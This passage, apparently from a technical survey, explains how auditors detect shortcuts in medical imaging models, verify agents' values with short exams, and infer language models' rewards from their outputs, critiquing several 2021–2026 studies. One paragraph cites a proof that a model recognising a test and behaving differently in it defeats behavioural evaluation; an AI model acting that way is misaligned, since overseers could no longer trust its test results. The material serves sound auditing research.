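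The researchers trained a network to identify which site a scan came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the site.

Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients, so training a model for a single hospital might not remove the shortcut.

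These networks showed that the clue was available. To test whether it affected pneumonia predictions, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the share of cases from each site varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at those two sites | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
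| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a scan's origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the training sites and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the site to predict pneumonia. This experiment required control over the training data, but the simpler comparison between sites requires only black-box access and labelled scans from another hospital.

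A shortcut can also work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that relies on the tube could score well everywhere and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The asthma pattern would probably also hold in a test at another hospital, for the same reason.

### Recorded race in medical images

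In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. When they tested the networks on data from other sources, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.80 to 0.90 for chest CT scans. For mammograms, they tested only on scans from the training source, and the AUROC was up to 0.81.

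The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race and didn't find one. Models given only age, sex, disease and body build reached just 0.65. Networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image was usually enough. Developers therefore can't remove the information by cropping or blurring a particular part of the scan.

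The method required scans with recorded race and the ability to train new networks, but no access to any diagnostic product. It shows that networks can learn to extract race from scans, but it does not show that a network trained to find disease does so. Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish new disparities in performance. They cite earlier work in which X-ray models more often missed disease in Black and female patients, and argue that models appear to use race. These gaps could also have other causes, such as errors in the diagnoses used for training.

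The result may not hold for every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

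### Present, decodable and used information

Information is present in a model if the model's activations vary with it. It is decodable if a particular method, such as a linear probe, can predict it from the activations in new cases. It is used if changing only that information changes the model's output. A model may never use some of the information it carries, and a particular probe may fail to decode information that the model does use.

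Suppose hospital A puts a metal token on all its X-rays and hospital B doesn't. Each provides 100 scans, and 80 of A's and 20 of B's show pneumonia. At both hospitals, a shadow is visible in 70% of scans with pneumonia and 30% of those without. Two networks each compute *h* (1 if there is a token, 0 otherwise) and *s* (1 if there is a shadow, 0 otherwise), but only one uses *h* in its output.

| | Output *s* + 2*h* | Output *s* |
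|---|---|---|
| AUROC at hospitals A and B | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| AUROC at a new hospital without tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probe's accuracy in detecting the token | 100% | 100% |
| Change in output when the token is painted out | −2 | 0 |

The 0.86 is the chance that the model ranks a random scan that shows pneumonia above a random one that doesn't. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of such pairs, the first scan is from A and the second is from B, so the token puts them in the right order. In 0.32 of pairs, both scans are from the same hospital, so only the shadow matters, and it has an AUROC of 0.7. In the remaining 0.04, the token puts them in the wrong order. The total is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.864.

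The held-out-site test reveals a problem with the first network, whose AUROC falls to 0.70 at the new hospital. The test doesn't identify the clue, however, and it would miss the problem if the new hospital also put tokens mainly on scans of patients with pneumonia.

The decoding probe can't distinguish the networks, because both compute *h*. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. For example, a network could store whether the token is present as two numbers, each 0 or 1, that are equal only when it is. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two numbers correlates with the token's presence, although a small neural network could learn to compare them.

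Editing the input gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a clue, and it requires only black-box access. But the auditor has to think of the token, and the edit must not change anything else that matters. The auditor also can't paint out a patient's race or age as they could a token.

### Shortcuts in models from 2025 and 2026

Developers now often build medical models on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data that can be adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, points out that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every model built on it.

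Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested six such models on eye photographs and chest X-rays by intervening on their activations. The difficulty is that a model may have a good reason to respond to signs of age. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, for instance, so removing information about age might also remove genuine signs of disease. The test handles this as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to predict the disease from the foundation model's activations.
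2. Remove the directions in the activations that correspond to age and sex, retrain the classifier and measure the loss in AUROC.
3. Repeat with ages and sexes shuffled among patients, to measure the loss from removing two irrelevant directions.
4. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, and repeat the comparison on these pairs.

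In the matched pairs, age and sex no longer predict disease, so the extra loss should disappear if the classifier used them as shortcuts and remain if the disease resembles ageing.

Removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and task, by as much as 0.09. After matching, no extra loss exceeded 0.005, which Sharma considers the smallest difference the test can detect. The smallest dataset had only 79 pairs, matched on age alone. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the losses. For enlarged hearts, a small loss remained after matching on age alone but disappeared after matching on sex as well, so an auditor who considered only age would have mistaken a shortcut for a biological signal.

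But the test can miss a real resemblance. When Sharma added an artificial disease signal along the age direction in one eye model, the smaller dose raised the original loss from 0.022 to 0.081. The extra loss after matching was 0.004, too small to count under the test.

Further training can strengthen a shortcut without affecting accuracy. After Sharma fine-tuned one model on a small glaucoma dataset, its AUROC was unchanged, but in healthy eyes its glaucoma scores tracked age almost twice as strongly as before.

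Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edited the inputs instead. They used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real X-rays with no recorded findings, then ran four publicly available models on the original and edited versions. Adding one disease changed every model's predictions for the others. Even in the model with the weakest effect, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

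Some of that change may have been correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images found enlarged hearts in at least 35% of the ones meant to show another disease. Training a new model on a mixture of real and edited scans largely removed the effect and generally improved accuracy. But each edited scan had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

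Language models that accept images can take a different shortcut and answer from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and five other models, all since superseded, on multiple-choice medical questions. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it. Guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. This suggests it had been using familiar combinations of questions and options, or had memorised some of the questions.

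A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%, so GPT-5 was using them to some extent.

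More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on standard tests overstates how well medical models reason about images. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unexpected differences in performance between demographic groups when models classified skin lesions after seeing worked examples.

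### Whether audits catch shortcuts before use

Researchers in the 1990s found the asthma rule before their models reached patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the cost problem in a product already in use across the United States. Auditors now have better tools, but Cooke and colleagues still found apparent shortcuts in models that developers had already released. None of these recent studies examined the checks that hospitals or regulators make before a model is adopted, so they don't show how often those checks succeed. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that there were not yet strong regulatory processes for detecting when models unexpectedly recognize race.

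Hospitals can run some checks themselves. Sharma proposes measuring whether a model's scores rise with age among patients who don't have the disease, which needs nothing from the model except its scores. A real link between age and the disease can't explain such a rise, because none of these patients has the disease. However, the hospital would need reliable diagnoses, and a model that passed could still rely on which scanner was used.

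Auditors also need a standard for deciding when a suspicious clue is a shortcut, since the same clue may be medically relevant in one case and not in another. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image questions, uses four levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest. At the first level, a rule or a model flags a possible clue. At the second, a model can still answer with part of the input missing. At the third, removing or neutralising the clue changes the model's behaviour. At the fourth, experts confirm that the edited question is still medically valid and depends less on the shortcut.

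Even a thorough audit of this kind can't show how many shortcuts it missed. To measure how many an audit catches, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, such as clinical models they have deliberately biased.

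## A short exam for checking an agent's values

The audits of medical models tested for particular flaws, but none defined what a model would have to do to pass. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) offers such a definition for agents that act in an environment. The goal is a short set of questions, like a driving test, that a human can put to any robot and that robots with the wrong values are guaranteed to fail.

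### What it means to pass

The human has a reward function *R* that gives each state of the environment a number. The value of a policy at a state is the total reward it can expect to collect from there. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor *γ* for each step of delay. The robot is *ε*-value aligned if

*V*_best(*s*) − *V*_robot(*s*) ≤ *ε* for every state *s*

where both values use the human's reward and *V*_best is the value of the best possible policy. Exact alignment means *ε* = 0.

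The condition covers every state, so a good average isn't enough. The agent that sought red things and averaged 0.99 would fail at *ε* = 0.5 because of the rare mazes where it scored 0. The robot's reward function can still differ from the human's, as long as the resulting behaviour is good enough.

The task is then to find the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates within chosen limits. A robot that isn't *ε*-value aligned may pass with probability at most *δ*_fpr (the false positive rate), and a robot that is *ε*-value aligned may fail with probability at most *δ*_fnr (the false negative rate). Solving this directly would require listing the policies a robot might have and searching every possible set of questions, which is impractical in all but the simplest environments.

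Brown and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest value under some reward function *R*′. A few facts about *R*′ then determine what the robot will do everywhere.

### Why explaining the right behaviour is not enough

They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, like the doors and redness in the earlier maze example. Let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the discounted number of times the agent expects to meet each feature if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a policy *π*. With weights *w*, the value of taking *a* is *w* · Φ(*s*, *a*). The policy is optimal if no single departure from it would pay:

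*w* · (Φ(*s*, *π*(*s*)) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0 for every state *s* and action *b*

Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a boundary through zero. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the consistent reward set, which contains every reward function that makes *π* optimal.

One example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The top row is white. The bottom row has a white cell on the left, a grey cell in the middle and the exit on the right. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into the edge. The human's weights are −1 for white and −4 for grey, the exit is worth 0 and ends the episode, and *γ* is 0.5.

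From the bottom-left cell, the short route to the exit crosses the grey cell. Its feature counts are (1, 0.5), so its value is −1 − 2 = −3. The long route goes through four white cells, with counts of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, 0) = (1.875, 0) and a value of −1.875. The human therefore wants the robot to go the long way round. Under a robot's weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), the long route is at least as good if

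1.875*w*₁ ≥ *w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂, or 0.875*w*₁ − 0.5*w*₂ ≥ 0

Each of the five cells has three wrong moves, which makes 15 inequalities. All 15 follow from this one and −*w*₁ ≥ 0, which means leaving at once is at least as good as waiting.

The weights (0, 0) satisfy both inequalities, but a robot that values everything equally could stand on the grey cell forever. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that the zero reward fits any policy unless the observer assumes that the agent uses all of its optimal actions. The weights (−1, −1.75) cause a milder version of this problem, because they make the two routes equally good, so the robot might take either.

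Brown and colleagues therefore define the aligned reward set as the reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too. To test for membership, they take the differences in feature counts between the human's best action and each worse one, stack them as the rows of a matrix Δ, and check that Δ*w*′ > 0 for the robot's weights *w*′. The inequality is strict, so the test rejects weights that rate a worse action as equal to the best one.

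| Robot's weights (white, grey) | −*w*₁ | 0.875*w*₁ − 0.5*w*₂ | In consistent set | In aligned set | Behaviour from bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4), same as the human | 1 | 1.125 | Yes | Yes | Long route |
| (−2, −5) | 2 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Long route |
| (−1, −1.75) | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Either route |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | Anything |
| (−1, −1.5) | 1 | −0.125 | No | No | Short route |
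| (1, −4) | −1 | 2.875 | No | No | Stays on white forever |

The robot with weights (−1, −1.5) fails the exact test, but its worst mistake leaves the human only 3 − 1.875 = 1.125 worse off. It would count as aligned for any *ε* of at least 1.125.

The proof that the strict test is sufficient works when the human has a single best action in every state, as in this grid, but it can fail when actions tie. Suppose a side path leads to a junction where the human is indifferent between left and right. The matrix may be calculated for a policy that turns left, while the robot would take the side path because it places a high value on what lies to the right. That robot can pass the test and still leave the human's preferred path.

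### Four kinds of question

The main theorem in *Value Alignment Verification* covers four kinds of question, each of which is enough for efficient, exact verification of a rational robot that shares the human's features. With *k* features and at most *d* possible next states after any action, the numbers of questions are as follows.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed | In the example grid |
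|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward at chosen states | At most *k* | 2 |
| The values of its states and actions | At most *k*(*d* + 1) | 4 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Grows logarithmically with the precision required | 2 |

The second and third kinds work by recovering the weights. Rewards at enough different states give linear equations to solve for *w*′. The rewards can be calculated from values, because the reward at a state is the value of taking an action there minus the discounted value of where it leads. Questions about preferences test the inequalities directly. In the grid, the human could ask whether the robot would rather take the long white route or the short grey one, and whether, in a white cell next to the exit, it would rather leave at once or wait a step.

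The same questions work for every robot, and the human never has to calculate the robot's policy.

### Why watching actions is not enough

Exact verification is impossible if the human can only watch what the robot does and can't assume that it is rational. If each question offers four moves and only one is right, a robot that chooses at random will pass a ten-question exam about once in a million tries. Adding questions makes this less likely, but no finite number brings the probability to zero. If a robot makes a wrong move 0.1% of the time in some state, there is a 37% chance that it will make no mistakes in 1,000 observations of that state.

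This result rules out certainty, so a human with only black-box access has to accept some false passes. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states in which to ask for an action. The first used "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average one. The second used the states that produced the non-redundant rows of Δ. The third, called SCOT, used the trajectories that would be most informative for teaching a learner the human's reward.

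The researchers tested these methods on robots with randomly chosen rewards in grids of various sizes. SCOT was nearly always right but occasionally passed a misaligned robot. The method based on Δ needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state exam got longer as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex, because it included questions about many states that were important for the same reason.

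The exact tests, based on reward weights or preferences, made no errors. In one grid, where the robot had to reach a green cell without entering water, two preference questions were enough. The robots satisfied every assumption of the theorem, so the perfect score confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the exam would work on a trained network. The comparison used only misaligned robots, so it measured false passes but not false failures.

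### A driving exam from human preferences

The researchers then dropped the assumption that the human can write down a reward function. In a driving simulator, the human answered questions about which of two trajectories was better. A program inferred a range of plausible rewards from the answers and turned the questions into an exam. It removed duplicates, questions whose answers followed from other answers, and questions where the two trajectories differed in estimated value by less than *ε*.

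When a simulated human answered questions according to a hidden reward, the best exams classified every test robot correctly. One exam needed only six of the 100 questions the program had asked. Asking the simulated human more than 50 questions added little accuracy. But the researchers labelled a robot as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on more than 1,000 questions of the same kind, again leaving out the close ones. The perfect score therefore means that a short exam predicted the result of a much longer one, and the researchers did not check the loss at every state.

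In a pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled each robot by looking at one trajectory and judging whether the driving seemed reasonable. In their appendix, they call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver would rarely reach.

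### Two environments for an infinite family

A robot that passes in one grid might still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to verify *ε*-value alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

The exam works like this:

1. Rescale the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.
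2. In every other state, give the robot two options. It can stay there forever, or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability *α* and otherwise to the worst, where it then stays.
3. In the first environment, set *α* slightly below the human's reward for the state, by a margin of *ε*(1 − *γ*)/2. The robot must choose to stay in every state.
4. In the second environment, set *α* above the human's reward by the same margin. The robot must choose to gamble in every state.

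With *ε* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the margin is 0.05. For a state worth 0.6 to the human, the robot must refuse a 55% chance of the best state and accept a 65% chance. A robot that values the state at 0.7 would refuse both gambles and fail. If the robot passes in every state, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the human's everywhere. Over an infinite future, errors of that size add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 for any policy. The robot may overrate its own policy by up to 0.5 and underrate the human's best one by up to 0.5, so the total loss is at most 1.

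The idea comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which uses similar gambles to discover an unknown reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The number of environments this requires grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. Verification needs only two environments because the human already knows which number to expect and only has to check either side of it.

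"Two" is the number of environments, however, and the robot must reveal its whole policy in each. With 1,000 states, that means almost 2,000 choices. The margin also shrinks as *γ* approaches 1, so it must suit the highest *γ* in the family. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which excludes a robot that values all states equally. Such a robot could give all the right answers by chance, and Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule it out.

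Few testers could build such gambles for a real system. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study the more realistic case of choosing from a fixed collection of environments. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, feedback from a grid without grey cells can't show what grey is worth. They used 50 small grids with different layouts and the same reward, and kept ten for testing. Their method chose grids that revealed different things about the reward, and needed only four to seven on average, depending on the type of feedback. The learned reward led to no loss in the ten test grids, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen questions did worse. The experiment taught a reward rather than checking one, but an exam needs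 the same variety of environments.

### Whether trained networks are rational

The exam can draw conclusions about all of a robot's behaviour from a few answers only because it assumes that the robot is rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions, and proves that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. A robot that takes the long white route may dislike grey and plan well, or like grey and plan as badly as possible. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations can predict the same actions everywhere. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity.

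Networks depart from rationality in systematic ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated fully visible grids. The model made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids became larger and had more walls. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An examiner who assumed the model was rational would conclude that it valued keys, when it may have been distracted. This is a small model, so its error rates are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

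Larger models may come closer to the assumption. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as language models grew, their preferences contained fewer cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and fitted a utility function more closely.

An examiner can also test for rationality first. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes tests based on theorems from economics. In one, a model repeatedly chooses how to spend a budget at different prices. If it buys bundle A when it could have afforded B, it should not buy B at prices where A costs strictly less. Some utility function explains all the choices if and only if they satisfy this rule, extended to chains of choices. However, Andrews emphasises that a model can pass with a terrible utility function. A model that passes could also break the rule with its next choice.

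Random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones. Many methods assume that an agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under this assumption. Fewer remain than for an optimal agent, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the agent considers it. But the assumption doesn't fit systematic mistakes, such as those of a model that keeps walking towards a useless key.

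A robot might also have the right reward and plan well, but be mistaken about how its environment works. The exam does not account for this, because its definition of rationality uses the true effects of each action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, even when the agent acts on a model of the world.

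### Features, answers and the human's own reward

Brown and colleagues consider the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be as complex as necessary, and that a robot can ask for new ones when it can't explain a person's input. This may work for a robot that is still learning from the tester, but a finished network has whatever features training gave it, and nobody has a list of them. Suppose the robot in the grid also values charging points. If the exam grid has none, the robot answers every question correctly but may abandon its task at the first charging point it meets. The two-environment exam doesn't need linear features, but it needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for a language model either.

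Later work measures agreement without shared features. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) replaces pass or fail with a score for how similarly a person and a reward function rank trajectories. If they agree on nine of ten pairs, with no ties, the score is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), uses a version of the score to train reward functions and proves that the best reward function remains the same when the preference data are noisy. Both papers evaluate a reward function that someone can run, but an auditor of a finished network usually has only its behaviour.

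Most networks can't be tested with the exam's first two kinds of question, because they have no reward function to output. Some have an output that estimates value, like the CoinRun agent's critic, but that estimate may not match what the agent does.

Which of two outcomes a language model says it prefers depends on how the question is put. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflicted. When both parts forced a choice, the two rankings from Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of only about 0.2. This rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation for many of them fell to around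 zero or below. An exam made up of forced choices would therefore record preferences that a model may not have. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the study didn't compare answers with real actions.

A model may also give the right answers only in the exam. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out an aligned model.

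The exam still assumes that the human knows the right reward. An exam based on the wrong one would approve the wrong systems. If a hospital had used medical cost as its reward, the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could have passed. The driving study relaxed this assumption by using preferences, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) does so by using demonstrations. Trinh's method calculates high-confidence limits on a robot's loss under a reward the robot never observes, so the robot can tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. But both methods infer the reward from people's choices, and people make systematic mistakes too. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people as much as to the robot, so the tester still has to assume something about how people err that their choices alone can't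 confirm.

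## Inferring a language model's objective from its outputs

The exam for robots starts from a reward function that a person already has. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem formally. It describes all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, which make up the consistent reward set discussed earlier.

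Any method that infers an agent's objective from its outputs has to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that this assumption will always be somewhat wrong, and that how much harm the error does depends on what the inferred reward is used for. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a good driver can use any reward that produces similar driving, but an auditor needs to know the driver's real motives.

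*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) infers a reward function from the outputs of small language models trained to avoid toxic text. The method produces a single function and does not show how many others would fit equally well. Bou and colleagues, from the same group, instead infer a probability distribution over reward functions. Their framework, the Alignment Auditor, then tests where the inferred reward can be trusted and uses it to train a new model.

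### A reward from pairs of outputs

The auditor needs a baseline model and a further-trained version of it. Both complete the same prompts, which gives pairs of outputs, with *o*⁺ from the trained model and *o*⁻ from the baseline. The method treats each pair as evidence that the trained model's objective favours *o*⁺ over *o*⁻, while allowing for exceptions.

The baselines in the main experiment were six open models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. The researchers added Llama 3.1 8B later. They trained each model by reinforcement learning to lower the score that a toxicity classifier gave its outputs, so the classifier supplied a known true reward. On a set of high-risk prompts, 12% to 26% of the baselines' outputs were toxic. Training reduced this to 2% or less for most models.

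To turn an output into features *φ*(*o*), the method averages the language model's internal activations over the text, which was about 20 tokens long. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of these features:

*R*(*o*) = *θ* · *φ*(*o*)

Before seeing any pairs, the auditor assumes that every weight in *θ* is probably near zero, with the same uncertainty for each. This starting belief, the prior, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *σ*₀². The chance that *o*⁺ is the preferred output follows the Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of curve that Brown and Young used for their maze agents' Elo scores:

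P(*o*⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αθ* · Δ*φ*)), where Δ*φ* = *φ*(*o*⁺) − *φ*(*o*⁻)

The constant *α* sets how reliably the model picks the output with the higher reward. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the model's choice in each pair gives the posterior, the auditor's updated belief about the weights. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so Bou and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, a normal distribution in which each weight has its own mean and variance and no two weights are correlated.

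### One update with two features

Suppose there are only two features, politeness and brevity, and the trained model's output is one unit higher on both, so Δ*φ* = (1, 1). Let *α* and the prior variance both be 1. The four sets of weights below are equally likely under the prior.

| Weights (politeness, brevity) | Chance of preferring *o*⁺ | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 44% |
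| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| (−1, −1) | 0.12 | 6% |

If we consider all possible weights instead of these four, the best mean-field approximation raises the mean of each weight from 0 to about 0.36. The variance of each weight follows the rule

1/*σ*²_new = 1/*σ*²_old + *α*² Σ (Δ*φ*)² E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the chance of preferring *o*⁺, E averages over the new distribution, and the sum runs over the pairs. With one pair the last term is about 0.18, so the variance falls from 1 to 1/1.18 = 0.85.

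Bou and colleagues track the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the posterior. In a mean-field approximation, this equals the sum of the logarithms of the variances. Here it falls from 0 to 2 × ln 0.85 = −0.33. The auditor has learned something about the two weights together, but not which one matters more.

### Results for toxicity and helpfulness

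The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They also applied the method to helpfulness, using a public dataset of conversations and treating a separate model's helpfulness scores as the true reward.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
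| AUROC on single outputs | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

For toxicity, the reward inferred from the 8B model separated toxic from harmless text well. Helpfulness was harder to infer, and the larger model hardly improved the result. Calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction is right, even increased with model size. But good calibration can mean little, and Bou and colleagues describe some of the smaller models as "calibrated but uninformative", like a forecaster who gives every match a 50% chance.

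The calibration figures can't describe the same predictions as the accuracy figures. When the reward orders a pair wrongly, it gives the right order a probability below 0.5, which adds at least 0.25 to the squared error. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the average squared error must be at least 0.062, but the reported figure for the 1B model on toxicity is 0.053. The researchers rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, which probably explains the difference. An auditor who used the posterior's probabilities without rescaling them might find them less reliable.

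### What a narrowing posterior shows

In the toxicity experiment with the 1B model, the log-determinant fell in every round. Bou and colleagues take this as direct evidence that ambiguity between reward functions is shrinking, and suggest that a rise would be a warning sign of conflicting data or a badly specified reward.

But the rule for the variances prevents a rise. Every term it adds is positive, so once the fitting has converged, each round of pairs narrows the posterior, even if the reward is wrong or the labels have been randomly swapped. The fall reflects that the auditor has processed more data, so it can't serve as the warning the researchers propose. For helpfulness, for example, the 8B model's log-determinant reached −1,184 while its AUROC stayed at 0.70.

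Comparing total log-determinants between models is also misleading. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 activations per token at each layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. If the features used all of them, the log-determinant for toxicity averages −0.44 per weight in the small model and −0.31 in the large one. The large model's total is lower only because it covers more weights, although Bou and colleagues cite the lower total as a sign that the model's reward is easier to identify.

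The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after a single round, but the single-round reward ordered slightly more pairs correctly (76.0%). In exact Bayesian updating, the same pairs produce the same posterior whether they arrive together or in batches. The extra narrowing of the posterior must therefore come from additional pairs or from the approximation.

The mean-field approximation ignores correlations between weights, so it typically underestimates uncertainty, as Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) note in *Variational bagging*. Suppose politeness and brevity always differ together in 400 pairs, with the trained model's output one unit higher on both in 300 pairs and one unit lower on both in 100. The data then show that the two weights add up to about 1.1, but (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1) fit equally well. The exact posterior puts each weight at 0.55, give or take 0.71. The mean-field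 approximation puts each at 0.55, give or take 0.11, which makes the individual weights look well determined when they aren't.

### Injecting irrelevant keywords

The second stage looks for inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the posterior became less certain about the resulting outputs. The variance of the reward separated these outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward. The toxicity classifier's score was close to chance.

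The classifier is a weak opponent, since nobody built it to notice odd keywords. The variance, on the other hand, responds to almost anything odd. Under the mean-field approximation it equals

Var[*R*(*o*)] = Σ *σ*ᵢ² *φ*ᵢ(*o*)²

The researchers standardised the features so each averages 0 in the training data, which makes the sum large for any output far from that average. They report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and an output's distance from the training data, and take this as confirmation that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. But the formula itself makes a high correlation likely.

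A check of this kind can find text that looks unlike the training pairs, but it is much less likely to find a shortcut that is present throughout them. It would not have flagged the metal tokens on the chest X-rays, because they were a normal part of the data. Bou and colleagues expect a reward model that has learned a shortcut to become overconfident rather than uncertain.

### Retraining on the inferred reward

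In the third stage, the researchers retrained the baseline with the posterior mean as its reward and compared the result with a run that used the toxicity classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was worse. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the classifier, and the outputs stayed fluent.

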